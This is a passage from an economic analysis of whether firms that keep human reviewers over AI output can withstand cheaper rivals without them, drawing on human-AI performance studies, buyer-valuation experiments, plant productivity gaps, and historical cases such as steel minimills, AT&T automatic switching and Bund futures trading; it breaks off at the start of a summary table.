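The calculation of b assumes that a reviewer improves the result, which is increasingly doubtful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Where the person was better at the task than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, presumably in part because people overruled it when it was right. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses came mainly in decision tasks and the gains in content creation, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone showed no overall effect.

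Two medical trials show no sign that adding a doctor raised the AI's average score. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians and a system designed for collaboration. Clinicians scored 82 to 85 per cent with the system, compared with 75 with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who worked with it.

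Average scores, however, are a limited guide to the value of oversight. A reviewer who stops only dangerous decisions might hardly change the average and still be worth the salary. The experiments mostly measured joint decisions, in which the person could alter anything.

Evidence from ordinary office work is more favourable to human involvement. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks with AI agents. People got the work moving again in 76 per cent of the 588 cases, and the agents recovered alone in 23 per cent. People usually helped by supplying missing context or diagnosing the problem, and took the work over in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Reviewers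 still have problems to catch, although much of the help people gave the agents is closer to managing the AI than to guarding against it.

Whether workers catch an AI's errors depends partly on how the firm organises the work. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read through an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. In the formula, it lowered h and left b roughly unchanged. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that workers who took over a chat because the AI had reached its technical limits kept service quality up. When the system called them in because the customer was already upset, they did much less well and put in less effort. Supervised AI made the standard chats shorter but substantially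 lowered their ratings compared with chats that people handled from the start. The experiment had no group with unsupervised AI, so it can't show how much worse the ratings would have been without the workers.

### Whether buyers pay for human involvement

The other part of b is what customers will pay for knowing that a person took part. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market to measure this, with real money at stake and 1,025 participants across three studies.

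In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started from a plain version of a familiar type of game, such as falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game before each round. For comparison, a language model wrote a single instruction for the same agent without testing the game. Participants then tried games by others and stated the most they would pay to play one for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A random draw set the price, and they bought the game only if the price was below their stated maximum, so they had no reason to misstate that maximum.

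People paid an average of 47 cents for games that the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for those with a human designer. The second study recruited 180 professionals from creative jobs, including game developers and graphic designers. In the third study, 549 new buyers valued the professionals' games alongside the others. The professionals' games still fetched less than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. One likely reason is that the AI contributed more ideas. Its one message averaged 235 words, while the professionals' messages for a whole game came to 89 and the amateurs' to 60.

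The designers did not expect this. Amateurs predicted that the AI's games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea. Watching the AI work seems to have improved their next games somewhat, but those games still sold for less than the AI's.

To test whether buyers prefer human work for its own sake, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game and didn't tell others. Uninformed buyers paid 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games, and informed buyers paid 6.0 cents more. Taken at face value, the human label was worth 0.8 cents, or about 2 per cent of the price of a human-designed game, but this difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The uninformed buyers had not guessed who designed the games, because they thought AI-designed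 and human-designed games were about equally likely to have a human designer. Telling buyers that their money would go to the person who made the game did not make them pay more for human-designed games either.

This is strong evidence against one human role, deciding what to build. The same AI agent wrote the code for every game, so the experiment compares a person with an AI only in that role. In such a market b is negative. A studio with human designers would earn less per game even before paying their wages, so it would have a reason to replace them even if they worked for free. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that the games were small, the sums modest and the design time short, and that the result may not carry over to markets dominated by stars, such as music.

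The experiment barely tests the value of safety review. Nobody checked the AI's games for harm or had the power to stop their release, and a bad game could waste a minute at most. Buyers had also tried each game before naming a price, so they didn't need anyone to vouch for it. Someone buying insurance can't try out a claim decision first. If people pay for human review anywhere, it should be where mistakes are serious and hard for the customer to detect.

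Job applications come closer to that case. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems that varied at random in six respects. A human decision-maker raised the probability that applicants chose a system by 27 percentage points. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 28.5 points. A right to have a person review a rejection raised it by 16 points, and this effect did not grow when the system made more errors. Applicants seem to want a person involved partly for reasons other than accuracy.

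The choices were hypothetical, though, and employers, rather than applicants, buy hiring systems. An employer gains from a human decision-maker only if good candidates would otherwise go elsewhere. People may also care more about who judges them than about who designs their entertainment, which would make the two experiments' results consistent.

The price premium needed to cover oversight varies widely between firms. If prices just cover costs and reviewers prevent no losses, customers would have to pay 2.5 per cent more at the insurer, 14 per cent more at the manufacturer and 97 per cent more at the online service. If insurance had a label that customers would pay 2 per cent more for, it would cover most of the reviewers' wages at the insurer, but the same premium would cover very little of them at the online service. Customers also differ in what they will pay. If a fifth of them would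 pay the full premium and the rest nothing, a firm with reviewers could lose four fifths of the market to cheaper rivals and keep the remaining fifth for as long as those customers were still willing to pay.

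## Comparing AI cost gaps with those of the past

The oversight cost gaps calculated for the insurer, the manufacturer and the online service range from 0.02 to 1.68, depending on the firm and the cost of review. A forecaster can reasonably apply past estimates of how customers respond to cost gaps if ordinary markets have long contained gaps of this size, but would otherwise be guessing beyond the data.

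### How far apart ordinary firms are

Factories that make similar products differ greatly in cost. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) compares plants within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. If both pay the same input prices, the less productive plant's unit cost is 1.92 times as high, which is a cost gap of 0.65. The standard deviation of this gap across industries is 0.17, so the ratio is about 2.7 in an industry two standard deviations above the average. In China and India the average ratio is over 5, a gap of more than 1.6.

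Other US data show wider gaps. If log productivity follows a bell curve, the standard deviations that Decker and colleagues found among factories imply a gap of about 1.0 between the same two percentiles. Different methods may explain part of the difference from Syverson's figure. But Decker and colleagues also found that productivity had become more unequal within industries, both among factories and among firms in most of the private economy, where they measured it as output per worker.

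Labour productivity varies even more. Dosi and colleagues measured it as value added (sales minus bought-in inputs) per employee. Within manufacturing sectors, the standard deviation of its logarithm averaged about 0.50 in France and Germany, 0.55 in the United States and almost 0.60 in the United Kingdom. A British firm one standard deviation above its sector's mean is therefore more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

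A threefold gap in labour productivity usually means a smaller gap in unit cost. Suppose the weaker firm spends 50 per unit on wages and 50 on everything else. A rival with 3.3 times its labour productivity spends 15 on wages and the same 50 on everything else, so its unit cost is 65 and the cost gap is 0.43. Syverson's ratio covers all inputs, so it is a better measure for oversight.

That ratio has errors in both directions. Most researchers measure output by revenue, which hides part of efficient producers' advantage because they tend to sell at lower prices. Studies that count physical units find larger gaps. But a plant with highly skilled workers looks productive if researchers count only the number of workers, even though it may pay higher wages for that skill and have no lower costs.

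Most of these gaps also fade, while the cost of reviewers persists. In the studies that Syverson cites, 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's productivity difference carries over to the next year, so a gap of 0.65 shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.21 in five years. A lasting gap of 0.68, like the online service's, is therefore less common than single-year data suggest.

### Where the oversight gaps fall

The table shows how often two plants picked at random from the same industry would differ in productivity by at least as much as each oversight cost gap, if log productivity follows a bell curve. One column uses the standard deviation that Syverson's ratio implies, 0.25, and the other uses the 0.40 that Decker and colleagues found in high-tech manufacturing. Two rows use review costs of 24 per cent of an expert's wage, taken from GDPval, OpenAI's study of office tasks.

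| Firm | Oversight cost gap | Cost ratio | Pairs at least this far apart (0.25) | Pairs at least this far apart (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 0.02 | 1.02 | 95% | 97% |
| Manufacturer | 0.13 | 1.14 | 72% | 82% |
| Manufacturer, GDPval review costs | 0.30 | 1.36 | 40% | 60% |
| Online service | 0.68 | 1.97 | 6% | 23% |
| Online service, free AI | 1.06 | 2.9 | 0.3% | 6% |
| Online service, GDPval review costs | 1.68 | 5.3 | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

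The insurer's and the manufacturer's gaps are smaller than the difference between two typical plants, so gaps of that size are common. The online service's gap of 0.68 is large, but it is about the same as the gap between Syverson's 90th and 10th percentile plants. The 1.68 gap is larger than nearly any in the US data, although gaps of about that size exist in China and India. Real industries probably have more extreme firms than a bell curve predicts, so the smallest percentages are likely too low.

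Productivity statistics could reveal the extreme case but not the ordinary one. Suppose half the firms in an industry where productivity has a standard deviation of 0.40 hire reviewers, regardless of their other costs. A cost gap of 0.13 would raise the standard deviation to 0.405, a change too small to notice, while a gap of 1.68 would raise it to 0.93.

### What AI has done to firms' costs so far

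Measured effects on real firms are smaller than these extremes. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, collects projections that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, with the highest values for countries heavily exposed to AI, such as the United States. Even at 1.3 points a year, the average firm would need fifty years to achieve a productivity gain as large as the gap between Syverson's two plants.

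The OECD note also reports significant productivity gains in field experiments, particularly among less experienced workers who use AI for more skilled tasks. If that holds generally, AI could narrow the gaps between the firms that use it, because those with the least experienced staff would gain most. However, the note describes an emerging "AI divide", in which large firms can afford to fit AI into their work and many small ones can't.

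These experiments compare people with AI to people without it, so they measure the saving from adopting AI, not the further saving from dismissing the people who check its output.

AI prices per task are falling quickly. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A cut of that size would raise the online service's oversight cost gap from 0.68 to 0.79, but the manufacturer's only from 0.131 to 0.134. Three such cuts would raise the online service's gap to 0.95, not far below its ceiling of 1.06. Cheaper AI alone would therefore leave that gap near the edge of the range seen in the US.

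Firms' spending on AI is a poor guide to how much labour the AI replaces. Rijo also reports that people who use Claude's business version for work other than coding cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month. At the wages used in GDPval, about $54 an hour, $75 would pay for less than an hour and a half of a professional's time. Perhaps most of these people use AI sparingly, but AI could also be doing a lot of work for that money. At the 76 cents that a GDPval task cost with GPT-5, $75 would pay for almost 100 tasks, each of which took an expert nearly seven hours.

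Revenue per employee can mislead too. Syverson warns that any measure based on a single input depends on how much a firm uses other inputs. An online service without reviewers might have very high revenue per employee because it employs hardly anyone, but its unit cost would still be about half its rival's.

Anthropic's accounts show the problem. Its first-half revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Unless Anthropic hired at the same rate, revenue per employee rose sharply. But the company also made a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash charge for changes in the value of financial items. Without that charge, it lost $8.3 billion, or spent roughly $1.50 for every dollar of revenue.

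Some of that spending presumably pays for future models. Still, customers may be paying less for AI now than they will once suppliers need to make a profit. If the online service's AI bill rose by half, its oversight cost gap would fall from 0.68 to 0.58.

### Rapid change in laboratories and modest projections elsewhere

Work has changed much faster inside the companies that develop AI. Anthropic described its own case in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. The main figures, reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), are that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work.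 Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which might be one line or a whole set of changes. Claude also does 26 per cent of the work of developing new models, up from almost none in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026).

Progress in AI has sped up far less than the output of code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR estimates Anthropic makes progress in AI about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

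A factor of 1.7 is a log gap of 0.53, which is smaller than the gap between Syverson's two plants. The comparison is loose because research speed differs from unit cost. The estimate is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A standard formula for bottlenecks shows how 45 times as much code can go with a speed-up of only 1.7. If a share s of the work becomes f times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

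1/(1 − s + s/f)

With f = 45, the result is 1.7 when s is about 0.42. Even instant coding would then raise the overall factor only to 1.73, because the other 58 per cent of the work would take as long as before. This calculation uses the amount of code to measure coding speed, which probably overstates it, since AI may write longer programs than a person would for the same purpose.

The range of work that AI can attempt is also growing fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data and found that the doubling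 time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error of that size equals only about four months of progress at the current pace.

A model that completes half of its 27-hour tasks fails at the other half. As AI takes on longer tasks, a firm can hand it more work, but the firm's reviewers may also have more to check.

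The OECD note projects gains of at most 1.3 percentage points a year for whole economies. These look modest beside the figures above, but an average can hide very large gaps in a few markets. If firms with 1 per cent of all working hours started from average productivity and doubled it within a year, they would add only 1 percentage point to the whole economy's gain.

### Whether AI gaps would be without precedent

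People who expect unprecedented gaps can accept all of these modest figures, because every factory in Syverson's data had to hire people, and even a badly run one paid wages broadly similar to its rivals'. With nearly free AI labour, one firm can avoid a cost that another still pays. On a single GDPval task, adding a human reviewer makes the AI's work 114 times as expensive, a log gap of 4.7, which is far larger than in any ordinary industry. A firm's overall gap is smaller only because it has other costs, and these shrink as AI takes over more kinds of work.

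The next table shows how the oversight cost gap grows as AI can replace more of a firm's former spending. The middle column uses the earlier assumptions for the invented firms, that AI costs 5 per cent of the wages it replaces and review costs 10 per cent.

| Share of original costs AI can replace | Gap with cheap review | Gap with GDPval costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.30 |
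| 80% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 1.68 |

The gap stays small for a long time and then rises steeply. It passes Syverson's 0.65 only when AI can replace about 94 per cent of the firm's original costs if review is cheap, or about 80 per cent with GDPval's review costs. Even if gaps stayed ordinary for years, that would therefore be weak evidence that they will remain so.

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast describes an automation gap because it compares all-AI work with all-human work. A company might still do best with AI researchers and a few people to check them, and the relevant cost for oversight is the cost of those few people.

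In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will be transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and his colleagues want to reform such bottlenecks, so they don't assume that the delays are permanent.

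They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Similarly, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI stays weak at such work, many firms could remain in the upper rows of the table.

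Evidence from factories supports the emphasis on organisation. In *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues surveyed 32,000 US manufacturing plants. Differences in management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, twice as much as differences in information technology. Forty per cent of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. A company that knows how to run one plant well often fails to run its others the same way, even though it has a strong incentive to.

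Slow organisations don't always keep cost gaps small, though. If most firms take ten years to reorganise around AI while a few new ones start out that way, the slowness of the majority creates the gap. Such newcomers seem likely, since, according to the OECD note, AI should lower barriers to entry and reduce the size a firm needs to be efficient. This would mostly be an automation gap. The oversight cost gap appears once both firms have handed their work to AI, so the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe should delay it. On present evidence, their view fits most of the economy better. It is less reassuring for services that consist almost entirely of work AI can do, where the gap could widen within a few years.

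### Which industries fall outside past experience

The manufacturer's gap stays well inside the historical range. For it to reach 0.65 with reviewer and AI costs unchanged, the manufacturer's spending on materials, rent, energy and similar items would have to fall by more than 90 per cent. An insurer's gap is even less likely to leave the range, as long as claims make up most of the insurer's costs. Businesses that depend on manual or in-person work also have small gaps, because AI can replace little of their spending. The OECD note reports smaller productivity effects for these businesses.

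Reviewers' wages may be a small part of an AI laboratory's costs. Anthropic spends about $24.6 billion in half a year. If a company with the same spending employed 1,000 reviewers at $500,000 a year each, they would add about 1 per cent to its costs. In a race between laboratories, the delay that reviewers cause would probably matter much more than their pay.

Cost gaps larger than those of the past are most likely in services such as translation, document drafting and online customer support, if people check every output and the firm has few other costs. If people check only a quarter of the work, the online service's gap falls to 0.22, which is ordinary by past standards.

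Even a gap of ordinary size may have different effects in these services. Manufactured ice hardly varies from plant to plant but is expensive to transport, so an efficient plant can't easily take customers from a distant, less efficient one (Syverson, 2004). Some of the large gaps in the factory data probably persist because of barriers like this. Transport costs don't protect an online service, because its customers can switch to a cheaper rival anywhere in the world.

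## Testing whether larger gaps bring faster selection

If markets respond to cost gaps in proportion, the selection response κ is the same for a gap of 0.02 as for a gap of 2, and a forecaster can apply the factory estimates to any AI-using firm. The view that the old data badly understate the pressure on oversight requires κ to rise with the gap. But κ could also fall as the gap grows if something other than cost limits how fast lower-cost firms can take over a market.

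### Two findings that seem to conflict

Fama and French's finding that profits revert faster when they are extreme or below the mean seems to support a κ that rises with the gap. CXO Advisory, an investment research service, interprets the faster return from extremes as a sign of stronger competitive pressure. If that is right, a firm with a very large cost disadvantage faces pressure more than proportionate to that disadvantage.

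Dosi and colleagues looked for a similar bend in the link between productivity and sales growth and found none. They compared a straight line with a flexible curve, and the line stayed within the curve's margin of error across industries and countries. Sorting firms into low, medium and high productivity gave the same result.

Both findings can be true, partly because profits can recover without any change in sales. Large losses also often come from one-off events. Suppose 80 per cent of an ordinary profit gap carries over to the next year. A firm with an ordinary gap of −2 points also writes off a failed software project, which costs it another 20 points. Its gap is −22 points this year and −1.6 the next, so it shrinks by 93 per cent. A firm with only the ordinary gap goes from −2 to −1.6, so its gap shrinks by 20 per cent. The first firm's profits revert much faster, although both firms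 face the same competition.

Profits may also behave differently near the average than far from it. *The competitive environment hypothesis revisited* used a threshold model, which applies different equations above and below a cut-off. Such a model can describe profits that drift freely while close to normal and return toward it only once the gap is large.

Closures affect the two findings in opposite ways. A firm that closes has no profit the following year, so it drops out of the profit data and the remaining loss-makers seem to recover quickly. It also has no sales growth to report, and Dosi and colleagues could not tell closures from missing records. Suppose 20 of 100 very costly firms close and the other 80 lose 5 per cent of their sales. The group has lost 24 per cent of its sales, but a researcher who sees only the survivors records a loss of 5 per cent. Even if closures become much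 more common as the gap widens, the survivors' growth could still follow a straight line.

Very large gaps are also too rare in these data to test. If log productivity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 14 of the 36,144 firms would be at least 1.68 below their industry's average, which is the size of the online service's largest oversight cost gap. Fourteen firms spread over four countries could hardly change the shape of the curve.

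### When cash runs out

When the gap is very large, the costlier firm's cash reserves may matter more than its growth rate. The online service spends 19.25 per unit with reviewers, and its rival spends 9.75 without them. If the price falls to 11, the service loses 8.25 on each unit, or 75 per cent of its revenue. With reserves equal to 30 per cent of a year's revenue at that price, it can continue for 0.30/0.75 = 0.4 years, or just under five months. If the reserves were instead 30 per cent of a year's revenue at a price of 20, they would last almost nine months.

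For a firm with unit cost c, facing a price p below c, the general formula is

years until the cash is gone = reserves as a share of yearly revenue / (c/p − 1)

The table applies it to the three invented firms, each with reserves of 30 per cent. A price of 11 is 12.8 per cent above the online rival's cost, so the middle column uses that margin for every market.

| Firm with reviewers | Oversight cost gap | Price 12.8% above rival's cost | Price equal to rival's cost |
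|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 0.02 | still profitable | 12 years |
| Manufacturer | 0.13 | about 30 years | 2.2 years |
| Online service | 0.68 | 4.8 months | 3.7 months |

The speed of selection is far from proportional to the gap. In the middle column, a firm with a gap below 0.12 can survive indefinitely because the price still covers its costs. A firm just above 0.12 survives for decades, while one at 0.68 survives for months. A slightly lower price lowers this threshold and cuts the manufacturer's survival time from thirty years to about two.

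Owners can put in more money, and a firm can survive at a smaller scale if some customers pay extra for reviewed work. The firm can also dismiss the reviewers, which would turn a loss of 8.25 per unit into a profit of 1.25 per unit at a price of 11.

### How fast cheaper firms can expand

The price will not stay at 11 while customers still need the costlier firms. If services without reviewers can handle only a tenth of the work, most customers have to buy from firms that spend 19.25, and those firms can't sell below that for long. The cheaper services can then charge nearly as much and keep the difference. The price falls steeply only when the cheaper services can serve most of the market.

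In a market of constant size, firms that start with 1 per cent of sales and double every year take 5.6 years to reach half of all sales, and another year to reach all of them. Reaching half takes 9.6 years if they grow by 50 per cent a year, and 3.6 years if they triple every year. The five months covered by cash reserves begin only near the end of this period, so the date of closure depends much more on the speed of expansion than on the size of the reserves.

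A large gap helps the cheaper firm pay for its expansion. At a price of 19.25, the cheaper online service earns 9.5 on every unit. If the capacity to supply one more unit a year costs about as much as that unit's running costs, 9.75, the service's profits alone would almost pay for doubling its capacity each year. On the same assumption, the manufacturer's rival, which earns 6 on a cost of 43, could grow by 14 per cent a year. Growth funded by profits therefore speeds up more than in proportion to the gap, though investors may supply the money long before profits could.

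A wider gap stops speeding up selection once cheaper firms are expanding as fast as they can. In the replicator equation, the logarithm of a cheaper firm's market share rises by κg a year while that share is tiny, and doubling the share raises the logarithm by 0.69. With κ = 0.40, the highest factory estimate, cheaper firms would have to more than double every year once g exceeds 1.7. If they can't expand faster than that, a gap of 3 has the same effect as a gap of 1.7, and a κ calculated from their sales would fall as the gap widened further.

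### Minimills in US steel

In some markets, a cheaper way of working displaced a costlier one. For these, as for US retail, dividing the yearly change in log odds by the cost gap gives the implied κ. The US steel industry is the cleanest case. Integrated mills make iron from ore in a blast furnace and turn it into steel, while minimills mostly melt scrap in an electric furnace. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013) studied the industry in *Reallocation and Technology*, using census records for 1963 to 2002. No plant could switch from one technology to the other, so minimills gained market share by opening and growing while integrated plants shrank or closed.

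Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that minimills were 7.5 per cent more productive, a gap of about 0.075 if both types of mill paid the same input prices. Minimills' share of hot-rolled bar was 24 per cent in 1977, 40 per cent in 1982 and 81 per cent in 2002. The log odds of that share rose by 2.60 over the 25 years, or 0.104 a year, so κ is 0.104/0.075 = 1.4, more than three times the highest factory estimate.

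The gap is uncertain, so κ is too. NBER's *Reallocation and Technology* (2013), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the productivity advantage as 11 per cent. When Collard-Wexler and De Loecker compared only plants with the same owner in the same state and year, the advantage rose to 18 per cent, which would reduce κ to 0.6. *US mini-mills are typically higher cost*, an analysis by the consultancy CRU, instead puts minimills at a cost disadvantage. Minimills can be more productive and still have higher costs because they buy different inputs. Scrap tends to cost more than the ore and coal that integrated mills use, and minimills' costs swing more from year to year.

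Those swings allow a rough test of proportionality. In 1972 the two types of mill faced similar input prices, but by 1982, after the energy crises, integrated mills' inputs cost almost 20 per cent more. If the difference averaged 15 per cent between 1977 and 1982, and materials made up 68 per cent of costs, the total gap in those years was about 0.17. The log odds rose by 0.15 a year, so κ was about 0.9. From 1982 to 2002 the log odds rose by 0.093 a year. If input prices had converged again and the gap was back to 0.075, κ was about 1.2. Change was faster when the gap was wider, but κ was no higher. This comparison depends heavily on the assumed gaps and covers only a small range.

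Lower costs also did not help minimills sell products that their furnaces could not make. In 1997 they made only about 15 per cent of sheet steel, which has to meet higher standards, and that share had been fairly stable. Integrated plants that specialised entirely in sheet in 1963 were about 31 percentage points more likely to survive to 2002 than those that made only bar.

Across the whole industry, the shift to electric furnaces was about half as fast as in bars. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports that electric furnaces' share of production rose from 38 per cent in 1991 to 61 per cent in 2010. The trade magazine Recycling Today reports a rise from 47 per cent in 2000 to 71 per cent in 2020. In both cases, the log odds rose by about 0.05 a year.

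Steel prices moved roughly as the capacity argument predicts. The first commercial minimill opened in the late 1950s, but real steel prices rose gradually until about 1980 and then halved between 1982 and 2000. From 1982 to 1984, when minimills already had a large share of bars and ingots, the prices of those products fell 10 per cent more than that of sheet. Demand for US steel had also collapsed, which would have pushed prices down anyway.

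Imports and trade unions don't seem to explain the minimills' advantage. Imports rose similarly for bar and sheet, and the advantage remained when Collard-Wexler and De Loecker compared plants within the same state, where union laws are the same.

### Automatic switching at AT&T

The replacement of telephone operators shows that a similar curve can arise without market selection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) traces how AT&T, a regulated monopoly for most of the twentieth century, replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. An inventor in Kansas City built an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, and they made up 32 per cent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last exchange changed over in 1978.

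During the 1930s the log odds of a telephone being dial rose by 0.116 a year. At that pace dial telephones would have passed 99 per cent in 1976, close to when the changeover actually ended. But AT&T converted one exchange after another by its own decision; customers had not left a costlier company for a cheaper one. A smooth S-shaped curve therefore doesn't prove that market selection is at work.

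AT&T's engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators, but Feigenbaum and Gross find that the number in a typical smaller city fell by just under half, because people still had to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They also find that total telephone employment fell by 30 per cent. If wages had been the only cost and the new equipment had been free, a 30 per cent cut would have meant a gap of 0.36. The real gap was presumably smaller, so the implied κ is at least 0.3, though here it measures how readily one company adopted a technology.

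Differences between cities give better evidence on the effect of the gap's size. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the cost of connecting calls by hand rises with this number, and a market ten times as large saves about a hundred times as much from automation. Of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 98 per cent had at least some automatic switching by 1940. The figure was 79 per cent for the next 50, 31 per cent for cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent for the rest. Larger savings brought earlier change, and the pattern suggests that an exchange switched once the saving exceeded the fixed cost of new equipment.

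Even where the saving was large, AT&T had to redesign much of its business. Operators had also timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and reported faults. The company needed new handsets, directories and a numbering system that people could dial. Preparing one exchange took two to three years. Feigenbaum and Gross call such work an integral task, because many other activities depend on it. If an insurer's reviewers also answer customers' complaints and supply evidence for the courts, dismissing them will take longer than one would predict from the wage saving alone.

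AT&T's monopoly may have slowed its switch to automatic exchanges, but it's hard to say by how much, because regulators also let the company earn a return on its investments, which encouraged it to buy machinery. State-owned telephone services in the United Kingdom and Australia took 64 and 79 years from their first automatic exchange to the end of manual service. They had different regulators but no more competition than AT&T, so we can't use them to judge how competition would have affected the pace.

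Container shipping had a similar obstacle. Feigenbaum and Gross note that cranes replaced dockworkers only alongside massive investment in ships, containers, ports and skilled labour. A shipping line with the right vessels saved little at a port without suitable cranes, so the gap a customer faced depended on the route. A single κ for the whole industry would mix the response to lower costs with the time it took to build ports.

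### Bund futures and the pull of a crowded market

The fastest of these episodes took place in finance. Bund futures are contracts to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds at a later date. Two exchanges offered nearly the same contract: LIFFE in London, where traders shouted orders across a floor, and the German exchange now called Eurex, where they traded on screens. Pirrong (2005) follows the contest in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*. Eurex had 24 per cent of the trade in 1993, about 35 per cent in January 1997 and 50 per cent a year later. By July 1998 it had more than 95 per cent, and by October more than 99.9 per cent.

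Pirrong concludes that a difference of around 3 per cent in total trading costs was enough to move the market. Between January and July 1998 the log odds rose by 2.94, or 5.9 a year. With a gap of 0.03, κ would be almost 200, about 500 times the highest factory estimate.

Most of that number cannot be a response to cost. Traders want to be where other traders are, because a busy market lets them buy or sell quickly without moving the price. Let s be the German exchange's share and n the value of having the whole market's traffic rather than none of it. A simple expression for its total advantage is

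g + n(2s − 1)

With g = 0.03 and an invented n of 0.10, the advantage is −0.02 at a share of 25 per cent, so the cheaper exchange would lose customers. The advantage is zero at 35 per cent, 0.03 at 50 per cent and 0.12 at 95 per cent. A fixed cost gap then produces years of no movement, followed by a sudden collapse.

The actual shift followed this pattern, with LIFFE losing about 1 percentage point of the market a month during 1997 and 8 points a month in the first half of 1998. Eurex had survived its weak early years because the German banks that founded it sent it their orders. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that the variable costs of trading were similar on the two exchanges. By November 1997 a large order moved prices about equally on both, according to Pirrong, so LIFFE had lost the benefit of having more traders. In January 1998 Eurex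 cut the fee for an extra trade to practically nothing for medium and large traders, and LIFFE waited until late March to reduce its own.

Regulation also mattered. In March 1997 the US futures regulator allowed Eurex to place terminals in the United States, and by October American brokers accounted for 18 per cent of its Bund trade.

Labour and equipment costs for screen trading were only about a third of those for the floor, a gap of 1.1. Using that figure instead of the 3 per cent difference reduces κ to about 5, which is still high. But screen trading did not take over every contract. The Independent reported in 1998 that London still dominated trading in short-term interest-rate futures, where its volume had risen 58 per cent that year. A spokesperson for the exchange said that those contracts were more complex and suited the floor better. Studying only Bund futures would therefore suggest,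 wrongly, that cheaper trading always takes over within months.

### What the episodes have in common

| Market | Cost gap | Period | Cheaper type's share | Yearly rise in log odds | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
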